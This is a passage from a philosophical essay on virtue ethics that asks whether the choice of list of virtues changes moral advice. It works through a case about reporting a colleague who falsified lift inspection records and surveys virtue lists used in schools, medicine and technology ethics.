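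Confucius discussed a similar case in the *Analects*. A governor boasted to him about a man so upright that he had testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that where he came from, fathers covered for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lay in doing so. He treated loyalty as part of uprightness, not as something that outweighs it, so he and the governor could have listed the same virtues and still given the son opposite advice.

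### When a change of list changes the advice

Loyalty made a difference to Nora because it introduced a reason that honesty, justice and courage had left out. Many additions to a list would not introduce a new reason. "Candour about safety", for example, responds to the same fact as honesty: the records are false. If Nora had already considered that fact properly, candour would give her nothing new to think about, just as Russell's magnificent man has no basic concern that a generous man lacks.

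If candour did change her mind, she must have misunderstood honesty, perhaps by treating it only as a rule against lying. Specialised words can therefore be useful reminders, but they should not change a verdict that was already correct. This also makes the enumeration problem less worrying, at least for advice, since an endless list might consist mostly of special forms of a few virtues.

An independent virtue such as loyalty can change the verdict, but only if it favours a different option and is important enough to outweigh the other considerations. The case against silence was much too strong for loyalty to outweigh when the tests had not been done at all, but it was weak when Tom had only backdated the forms. So an unsettled list does the most damage to advice when the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced, or when they all favour one option but only weakly.

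People can also distort a decision by counting one consideration more than once. Suppose Nora lists honesty, justice and courage in a column for reporting Tom, and loyalty in a column against. A colleague suggests adding candour, integrity and transparency to the first column. The score goes from three against one to six against one, although nobody has learned anything new about the lifts. Tom's brother could do the same for the second column by adding fidelity, solidarity and friendship.

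Nora should count the relevant facts, not the names of virtues. The records are false, and the tenants may be in danger. Tom is her friend, which may be a reason to treat him differently from other colleagues. He also took on her shifts, which is a separate reason, since she would owe something even to a stranger who had done that. Gratitude therefore counts separately, but fidelity doesn't, because it adds no further fact.

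Perhaps courage should not have its own entry on the list. Robert Adams sees it as the strength to act on whatever one cares about, so Nora's reason to report Tom has to come from something else. She might need just as much courage to stand beside him in front of the tenants.

A string of near-synonyms can sway someone weighing up an act in her head much as it would sway a tally of virtues for and against, though virtue ethicists do not recommend tallying. Loveless defends a stricter view in a dissertation, on which an act is right only if it conflicts with no virtue. Double counting would be harmless on this view, because an act that conflicts with honesty is already wrong, and conflicting with candour as well does not change the verdict. However, the view is very sensitive to independent virtues, because each one added to the list can rule out more actions but can never restore any. If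 loyalty forbids reporting Tom, and justice forbids silence, Nora may have no right option left.

### Replies on behalf of virtue ethics

Defenders of virtue ethics can reply, correctly, that most lists agree about most cases. It is hard to imagine a serious list of virtues on which Nora could let people ride in untested lifts. People also often know what they should do and only need to stop making excuses, and the thought "that would be cowardly" can help them whatever else is on the list. But Nora did not need philosophical advice to know that she should stop the lifts. She needed advice about Tom, and the lists differ on that case. The reply shows that an unsettled list does limited harm, but it doesn't help with the cases in which people are most likely to want advice.

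A better reply is that much of the guidance in virtue ethics comes from vice words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls our list of these "remarkably, and usefully, long" and gives thirty-two examples, from *irresponsible* and *feckless* to *disloyal*. Several apply to Nora's options. It would be irresponsible to say nothing, cold to email the manager and then avoid Tom in the canteen, and mercenary to ask Tom for money in return for her silence. She can reject all these options without knowing how many virtues there are. A single serious vice is usually reason enough to reject an option, though a single virtue is often not enough to justify choosing one.

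Vice words also suit people who fall short of virtue. Lomasky (2019), in *The Impossibility of a Virtue Ethic*, argues that genuine virtue is excellent and therefore rare, and that the more universal moral requirement is to moderate one's vices. For this reason he denies that virtue ethics can be a complete rival to the other theories. Even if he is right, a timid woman may learn more from "don't be feeble" than from trying to imagine what someone much braver would do.

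It is less obvious that people agree more about vices than about virtues. The encyclopedia's examples also include *unenterprising*, but a monk would not be troubled by being called that. And anyone who accepts *disloyal* as a criticism already counts loyalty, or something close to it, as a virtue.

Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, mentions that Paul Keating, then Australia's prime minister, put his arm round the Queen's waist to guide her to her place. Many people thought this was disrespectful and therefore wrong, but he may only have been following Australian habits of informality and equality. To decide whether "disrespectful" was a fair criticism, we would have to know whether deference to a monarch is a virtue. So vice words answer the objection in many cases, including most of Nora's options, but they fail when the vice is simply the opposite of a disputed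 virtue.

Practical wisdom helps in a different way. Hursthouse thinks many conflicts between virtues are only apparent, and arise because someone has misapplied a word. A person who hesitates to reveal a hurtful truth may believe she must choose between honesty and kindness, when in fact hiding that sort of truth is not kind. Similarly, a wise friend would see that letting Tom go on signing until a lift falls is not loyal to him. This is often good advice, and it explains why adding loyalty to the list did not make silence right.

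However, people use practical wisdom to settle conflicts between virtues they already recognise. If Nora thinks that friendship gives her no special reason to go to Tom first, she has no conflict to settle, and being wise about honesty and justice will not create one. A defender could answer that a truly wise person would know that friendship matters. That may be so, but people who disagree about loyalty will also disagree about who is truly wise. The appeal to practical wisdom therefore answers the objection that the virtues conflict, but not the objection that we do not know which traits are virtues.

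Hursthouse's main answer to the second objection is the partners-in-crime reply, that rival theories have disputed foundations too. If Nora consults a colleague who believes in moral rules, he will have to decide whether people have special duties to their friends, which is the same difficulty put in terms of duties. The reply shows that other theories share the problem, but it does not make Nora's decision any easier.

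Hursthouse also responds to critics who complain that virtue ethicists have to rely on disputed beliefs about what is worthwhile. She asks what it would be like to get advice from someone who didn't rely on such beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to know whether to tell her father that he has cancer, and her adviser says that he has no views about what matters in life, or that his views are probably wrong but will not affect his answer. She would be foolish to listen to him. Likewise, Nora would have little use for an adviser with no opinion about whether friendship matters.

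Hursthouse's argument meets part of the objection, because it shows that advice is no worse for depending on a view about what is worth caring about. If two advisers disagree about loyalty, we should expect them to advise Nora differently, and a theory that gave her the same answer either way would leave something out. But Nora cannot use this argument to decide which adviser to believe. She would need the arguments for and against counting loyalty as a virtue, and a virtue ethicist who has no such arguments can only tell her what follows from each list.

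### Three standards for right action

How much the list matters also depends on how good an action has to be in order to count as right. Swanton does not use Hursthouse's formula, partly because even wise people can be ignorant. A well-meaning government might follow the best available advice and adopt an environmental policy that proves disastrous, and Swanton denies that such a policy is right. She starts from whether an action succeeds. On her account, an action is generous if it hits the *target* of generosity, which usually means benefiting someone, and it is right if it is virtuous overall. She distinguishes three versions of this standard:

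1. **Best:** a right action is the best one possible in the circumstances, or one of the best.
2. **Good enough:** a right action is good enough overall, even if another would have been better.
3. **Not overall vicious:** a right action is any that is not vicious overall, even if it is not virtuous either.

The table applies these standards to the original case, in which Tom did not do the tests. Nora could report him at once, go to him first, say nothing, or ask for a fresh inspection of all eleven lifts without explaining why. The fourth option would protect both the tenants and Tom but leave the false records in place. The entries are judgements that a reader could dispute.

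| Standard | Right actions if the list is honesty, justice and courage | Right actions if the list also includes loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Reporting Tom at once | Going to Tom first |
| Good enough | Reporting at once or going to Tom first | The same two, and perhaps asking for a fresh inspection |
| Not overall vicious | Anything except saying nothing | Anything except saying nothing |

The first standard is the most sensitive to changes in the list. When two options are close, adding one virtue can make the second-best option the best, so that the action that was right no longer is. On the second standard, it does not matter if the top two options change places, because both are right. There, the list matters only for options near the borderline, such as the fresh inspection.

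The third standard is usually the least sensitive to changes in the list, since people can fall short of a virtue without showing a vice. Swanton's example is a gift that is neither stingy nor generous. Adding loyalty to the list would matter here only if disloyalty were also a vice, and one serious enough to make reporting Tom behind his back vicious overall.

Standards that are less sensitive to the list also give less advice. Nora wanted to know whether to go to Tom or to the manager, and the second standard permits either. Some philosophers would be satisfied with that. Duclos thinks useful guidance from virtue ethics should offer a range of acceptable actions, not a procedure that picks out one. Nora would at least be relieved to know that she could not go badly wrong with either choice. From the third standard she learns only that she must not keep silent, which she already knew.

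In 2001 Swanton preferred the first standard, though she softened it by calling actions "all right" if they were neither the best nor vicious overall. According to Miller's review of her 2021 book, *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, she now holds that an action is right if it hits the targets of the relevant virtues "to a sufficient extent". Her account of right action therefore now depends less on the list.

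Her account of wrong action still depends heavily on it. Miller reports that she now explains wrongness as a sufficiently serious failure to hit the target of a relevant virtue. He objects with a case from Julia Driver, in which Bob is dying of kidney disease and only his brother Roger can save him. Giving up a kidney would not make Roger's life any worse, but he refuses. Miller thinks this is bad but not wrong, although it is surely a serious failure of generosity. His objection also matters for the list, because on such an account every independent virtue we add creates a new way to act wrongly. If loyalty is on the list, reporting Tom without speaking to him may be wrong even though it hits the targets of honesty and justice.

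Swanton also denies that a virtue always counts in favour of an action. In one example, Tim leaves a conference conversation he is enjoying to talk to a lonely stranger, who could have made more effort himself. This is kind, but Tim is always sacrificing his own interests in this way and has resolved to stop. Swanton thinks the kindness of his action counts against it here. Her 2021 book therefore treats v-rules as giving *default* reasons, which hold for the most part. If Nora has spent years making excuses for her friends, the loyalty of going to Tom first might count against doing so. Even a proof that loyalty is a virtue would therefore not settle whom she should go to first.

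## How schools, medicine and technology ethics choose a working list

A lift company that wanted its engineers to handle cases like Tom's well would have to decide which traits to look for when hiring and which to encourage in apprentices, without waiting for philosophers to agree about loyalty. Schools, hospitals and people who write about new technology are in a similar position, and some of them have drawn up lists. They mostly ask what people in a certain role have to do, and then which traits would help them do it.

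### Schools

James Arthur founded the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues, a research centre at the University of Birmingham, in 2012. Its *Framework for Character Education in Schools*, now revised twice, sorts virtues into four groups and gives examples of each (Jubilee Centre, 2022).

| Group | What the traits are for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Judging well and seeking knowledge | Autonomy, critical thinking, curiosity, judgement, reasoning, reflection, resourcefulness |
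| Moral | Acting well where a situation calls for an ethical response | Compassion, courage, gratitude, honesty, humility, integrity, justice, respect |
| Civic | Responsible citizenship and the common good | Citizenship, civility, community awareness, neighbourliness, service, volunteering |
| Performance | Putting the other three kinds into practice | Confidence, determination, motivation, perseverance, resilience, leadership, teamwork |

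Practical wisdom connects all four groups and deals with conflicts between virtues. The centre's academics trace the first three groups to Aristotle. Several writers on character education had added performance virtues, mostly independently and apparently for different reasons. According to the foreword, schools and policy-makers now give these traits too much weight. Pupils should learn that determination, for example, gets its value from the ends it serves. This is sensible, since determination can make a bully more harmful.

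The centre says it is "neither possible nor desirable" to give an exhaustive list of moral virtues for all schools, because the virtues depend partly on people's constitution, age and circumstances. One of its examples is that people in a war zone may need different virtues from people in a peaceful village. Similarly, Tessman's union organiser needed a suspicion that her grandchildren would not. Another of the centre's examples, that temperance in eating differs between an Olympic athlete and an office worker, is less relevant. It shows only that one virtue can require different meals, which Aristotle accepted without changing his list.

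The centre therefore advises head teachers to invite the whole school community to choose its own priority virtues. It expects people of every culture and religion to recognise its examples of moral virtues, but it does not argue for each one. Loyalty, patience, forgiveness and temperance are not among them, though the centre has not rejected these traits, since its list only gives examples. It is harder to see why the centre lists volunteering, which is an activity that a pupil may do purely to improve her university application.

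If each school chooses its own virtues, a school that is proud of its exam results might choose confidence and perseverance and leave out compassion, which its pupils may need more. Eton College's *Virtue Literacy* describes a partial safeguard, a character journal that starts by giving pupils a list of virtues from each of the four groups.

Other schools have used Peterson and Seligman's 24 character strengths. Two American school leaders, David Levin of the KIPP charter schools and Dominic Randolph of Riverdale Country School, wanted a shorter list. The journalist Paul Tough reported in 2011 that Peterson picked out strengths his research had linked to achievement and satisfaction with life, and that Levin and Randolph then replaced love with curiosity. Their final list was zest, grit, self-control, social intelligence, gratitude, optimism and curiosity.

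Honesty, kindness and fairness are missing from KIPP's list, although people in most countries rank these near the top of their own strengths. The omission makes sense if the list is meant to help pupils from poor families get through university, which was one of KIPP's main aims, but nearly everything on it could also help someone succeed at fraud.

### Medicine

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician, and the philosopher David Thomasma tried to derive doctors' virtues from the purpose of medicine. *The virtues in medical practice* (Pellegrino and Thomasma, 1993) devotes a chapter to each of eight virtues: fidelity to trust, compassion, practical wisdom, justice, fortitude, temperance, integrity and self-effacement.

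The derivation is clearest in a later essay, *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient* (Pellegrino, 2005), which starts from the meeting between a doctor and a sick person, who is anxious and dependent and has to trust somebody who could exploit him. Its purpose is the patient's good, which has four levels. From lowest to highest, they are his medical good, his own view of what is good for him, his good as a human being, and his spiritual good. The higher levels take priority. For example, a blood transfusion may be medically correct for a Jehovah's Witness, but Pellegrino denies that it could heal him, because it would violate his spiritual good.

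Pellegrino then names six virtues and gives a reason for each. Healing depends on trust, so doctors need fidelity. Patients are vulnerable, so doctors must partly suppress their self-interest. They need intellectual honesty because practising beyond their expertise does harm, and compassion because they have to understand what each patient is going through. Courage helps them pursue the patient's good despite commercial pressure, and prudence helps them choose treatments that are technically and morally suitable. Pellegrino argues for his list much more fully than Aristotle did for his.

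However, the argument does not produce one definite list. These six virtues leave out justice, temperance and integrity, which were among the eight of 1993, and add intellectual honesty. Pellegrino calls the six only "some of the most essential", so he is not contradicting himself. But four of the original eight are the cardinal virtues that Aquinas defended, and *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context* (Olivieri, 2018) describes the book's theory as Aristotelian and Thomistic, so those four probably did not come from the purpose of medicine alone.

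Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979, reach their list differently. They begin with four principles: respecting patients' decisions, avoiding harm, doing good, and distributing care fairly. They base these on what they call the *common morality*, the norms that everyone committed to morality shares. In *The “Four Principles” at 40*, a guide for teachers, Shea (2019) explains that Beauchamp and Childress treat caring as the virtue that should orient health professionals and add five "focal" virtues, which he presents as aspects of caring. The table matches these five with Pellegrino and Thomasma's eight.

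| Pellegrino and Thomasma | Beauchamp and Childress |
|---|---|
| Compassion | Compassion |
| Integrity | Integrity |
| Fidelity to trust | Trustworthiness |
| Practical wisdom | Discernment |
| Justice | Not one of the five, but one of the four principles |
| Fortitude | No direct counterpart |
| Temperance | No direct counterpart |
| Self-effacement | No direct counterpart |
| No direct counterpart | Conscientiousness |

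The two pairs differ largely because they see medicine differently. For Pellegrino and Thomasma, medicine exists to heal vulnerable people, and doctors are always tempted to abuse their power over them, so self-effacement needs its own place on the list. Beauchamp and Childress do not derive their ethics from a purpose peculiar to medicine. *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) rejects the view that medical ethics is independent of ordinary morality. In their view, doctors mainly need to care about their patients and apply general principles well. Discernment keeps fears and personal attachments from distorting doctors' judgement, and conscientiousness means trying to do what is right because it is right.

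Nothing in those two definitions is specific to medicine, which helps explain why Social Work Today could recommend the same five virtues to social workers. Pellegrino's reasoning also extends to other professions, but he has to restate the purpose for each one. People come to a lawyer for justice, to a teacher for knowledge, and to a minister of religion for union with God.

Both approaches have weaknesses. Pellegrino objects that the common morality is a social construction and could change. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that nobody can weigh the four principles against each other without a theory of what is good for people, and that Beauchamp and Childress lack one. Pellegrino has such a theory, but many doctors would reject his ranking of spiritual good above everything else. He reports that an international project at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute,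 reached no consensus on the purpose of medicine. All but one of the contributors preferred to speak of goals that society sets through debate rather than ends that belong to medicine by nature.

In practice the two lists may differ less than their lengths suggest. Suppose a surgeon whose hospital pays her for each operation is tempted to recommend one her patient does not need. Either list gives grounds to condemn the operation. Pellegrino would say she lacks self-effacement. Beauchamp and Childress can say she lacks discernment, because the money has influenced her judgement, or trustworthiness, because her patient should be able to rely on her motives.

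### Technology

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, had to choose virtues for people whose circumstances she could not fully predict. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) she proposed twelve "technomoral" virtues: courage, justice, honesty, humility, self-control, magnanimity, care, empathy, civility, perspective, flexibility and technomoral wisdom. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* says the list addresses what sort of people will deal well with emerging technology and what qualities they will need to flourish.

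Vallor thinks fixed rules cannot keep up with technical change, and that consequences are very hard to calculate when nobody knows how people will use or combine new inventions. She considers good character more adaptable. She also argues that because technology now lets people communicate across the world, they can pursue goods such as intercultural understanding and global justice, and need the traits that help them achieve these. The blog Technoccult (2018) notes that she takes the idea of goods internal to a practice from MacIntyre.

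Vallor also consulted Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she admits that these traditions differ deeply about the content of the virtues, so she looks for what they share in their accounts of how people develop good character. All three, for instance, value habit, self-examination and attention to what matters morally in a situation. Her claim that almost all societies value the twelve traits gives the list some support beyond its usefulness, although she also says that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like.

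The reviewer doubts that all twelve are separate virtues. An Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are features of *any* virtue, since a courageous or generous person has to adapt to circumstances and see things in proportion. The reviewer also suggests adding *discretion* and *resolve*. Discretion would guide what people share when hundreds of acquaintances from different parts of their lives can read the same post. Resolve would help them keep their moral outlook while meeting people who see things very differently.

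Resolve and flexibility could conflict, which is why Peterson and Seligman left flexibility off their list. A person with both would need practical wisdom to know when to hold firm, and Vallor could fairly say that technomoral wisdom serves that purpose. But if wisdom provides that judgment, the Aristotelian's doubt about counting flexibility as a separate virtue looks stronger.

Howard, in *Technomoral civic virtues*, wants to extend Vallor's theory to virtues of citizenship, which form their own group in the Jubilee Centre's framework. Curzer (2018), in *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech*, proposes eight ways technology should transform the virtues Vallor lists. Vallor can welcome such proposals because, as *Shannon Vallor's “technomoral virtues”* explains, she presents her list as a starting point that people should revise as technology changes. Unlike Snow, who proposed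 "techcheck", Vallor mostly keeps the old names and asks what these virtues now involve.

### Traits that suit a role but not a person

Vallor and Pellegrino both start with a purpose and choose traits that serve it, though Vallor's list is for nearly everybody and Pellegrino's is for doctors. Starting with a purpose makes disagreement easier to handle, because someone who wants to add a trait has to say what it would help people do. It also lets people with different theories of virtue work together. A hospital committee can agree that nurses need compassion without deciding whether compassion is a virtue because of its effects or because it is good in itself.

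However, a role can reward traits that are bad in a person. Shea mentions that early nursing codes emphasised obedience to physicians, even when the nurse disagreed, whereas modern codes put caring for the patient first. If a nurse's purpose was to carry out doctors' orders promptly, obedience was the trait she needed. But an obedient nurse who noticed that the doctor had prescribed ten times the normal dose might still have given it.

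Pellegrino could answer that the early codes misdescribed the nurse's role, since orders matter only because they help the patient. That is a good answer for nursing, but not for every job. A debt collector's purpose is to recover money, and a talent for frightening people may serve that purpose well. We could describe his role more kindly, as helping people to meet their obligations, but then we would be deriving his purpose from our view of how he should behave, instead of the reverse.

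Pellegrino has another answer that also applies to the debt collector. He follows Aristotle in saying that a virtue both makes a man good and makes him do his work well. Frightening debtors may be good for business, but it does not make anyone a good man. The Jubilee Centre similarly requires performance virtues to serve morally acceptable ends, and Beauchamp and Childress expect professional rules to conform to common morality. Beaty (2023) connects roles with "a good human life" and calls some of them morally salient, which suggests another way to exclude roles that no good life could include.

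These restrictions deal with the objection, but they rely on moral standards that do not come from the role. To reject the debt collector's talent, we must already believe that cruelty is a vice. So the method works well for choosing which accepted virtues matter most in a job and explaining what they require there, but it cannot establish which traits are virtues in the first place.

Some cases are difficult even when the role is clearly a good one. A surgeon who feels very little when her patients suffer may have steadier hands, but the same coldness may make her a poor mother. Olivieri says doctors should use prudence to find a point between impersonal objectivity and an involvement that clouds their judgement. That is probably right for most surgeons. But if the coldest surgeon in the hospital also had the best survival rates, many patients would choose her for something they would have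 to admit is not a virtue.

### Whether the choice of list changes results

Choosing different virtues can change what people tell each other to do, as it did in the nursing codes, but it is harder to show that the choice affects how well pupils or patients fare. An article on the University of Birmingham's website (Green, *Character*) says that studies prove character education can improve exam results, job prospects and mental health. The university has an interest in this conclusion, since the Jubilee Centre belongs to it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that teaching one list of virtues works better than teaching another.

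In a study reported in 2009, Seligman and four colleagues randomly assigned 347 American pupils to English classes with or without lessons in positive psychology. In the lessons, pupils identified their main strengths among the 24 and practised using them. Pupils who had the lessons enjoyed school more, and their teachers and mothers reported better social skills. The pupils' own reports of depression, anxiety and character strengths did not improve. The study compared the lessons with ordinary English classes, so it also cannot show whether the Jubilee Centre's virtues, or seven strengths instead of 24, would have worked as well.

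A direct test would give similar schools different lists, keep the teaching methods and number of lessons the same, and follow the pupils for years. Measuring character would be a problem. The Jubilee Centre warns against relying on pupils' self-reports and against adding up scores into a profile of each child's character, while KIPP put its seven strengths on a "character report card". The researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. If pupils who learned about zest and grit got better exam results, but pupils who learned about honesty and kindness treated each other better, the schools would still have to decide which result mattered more.
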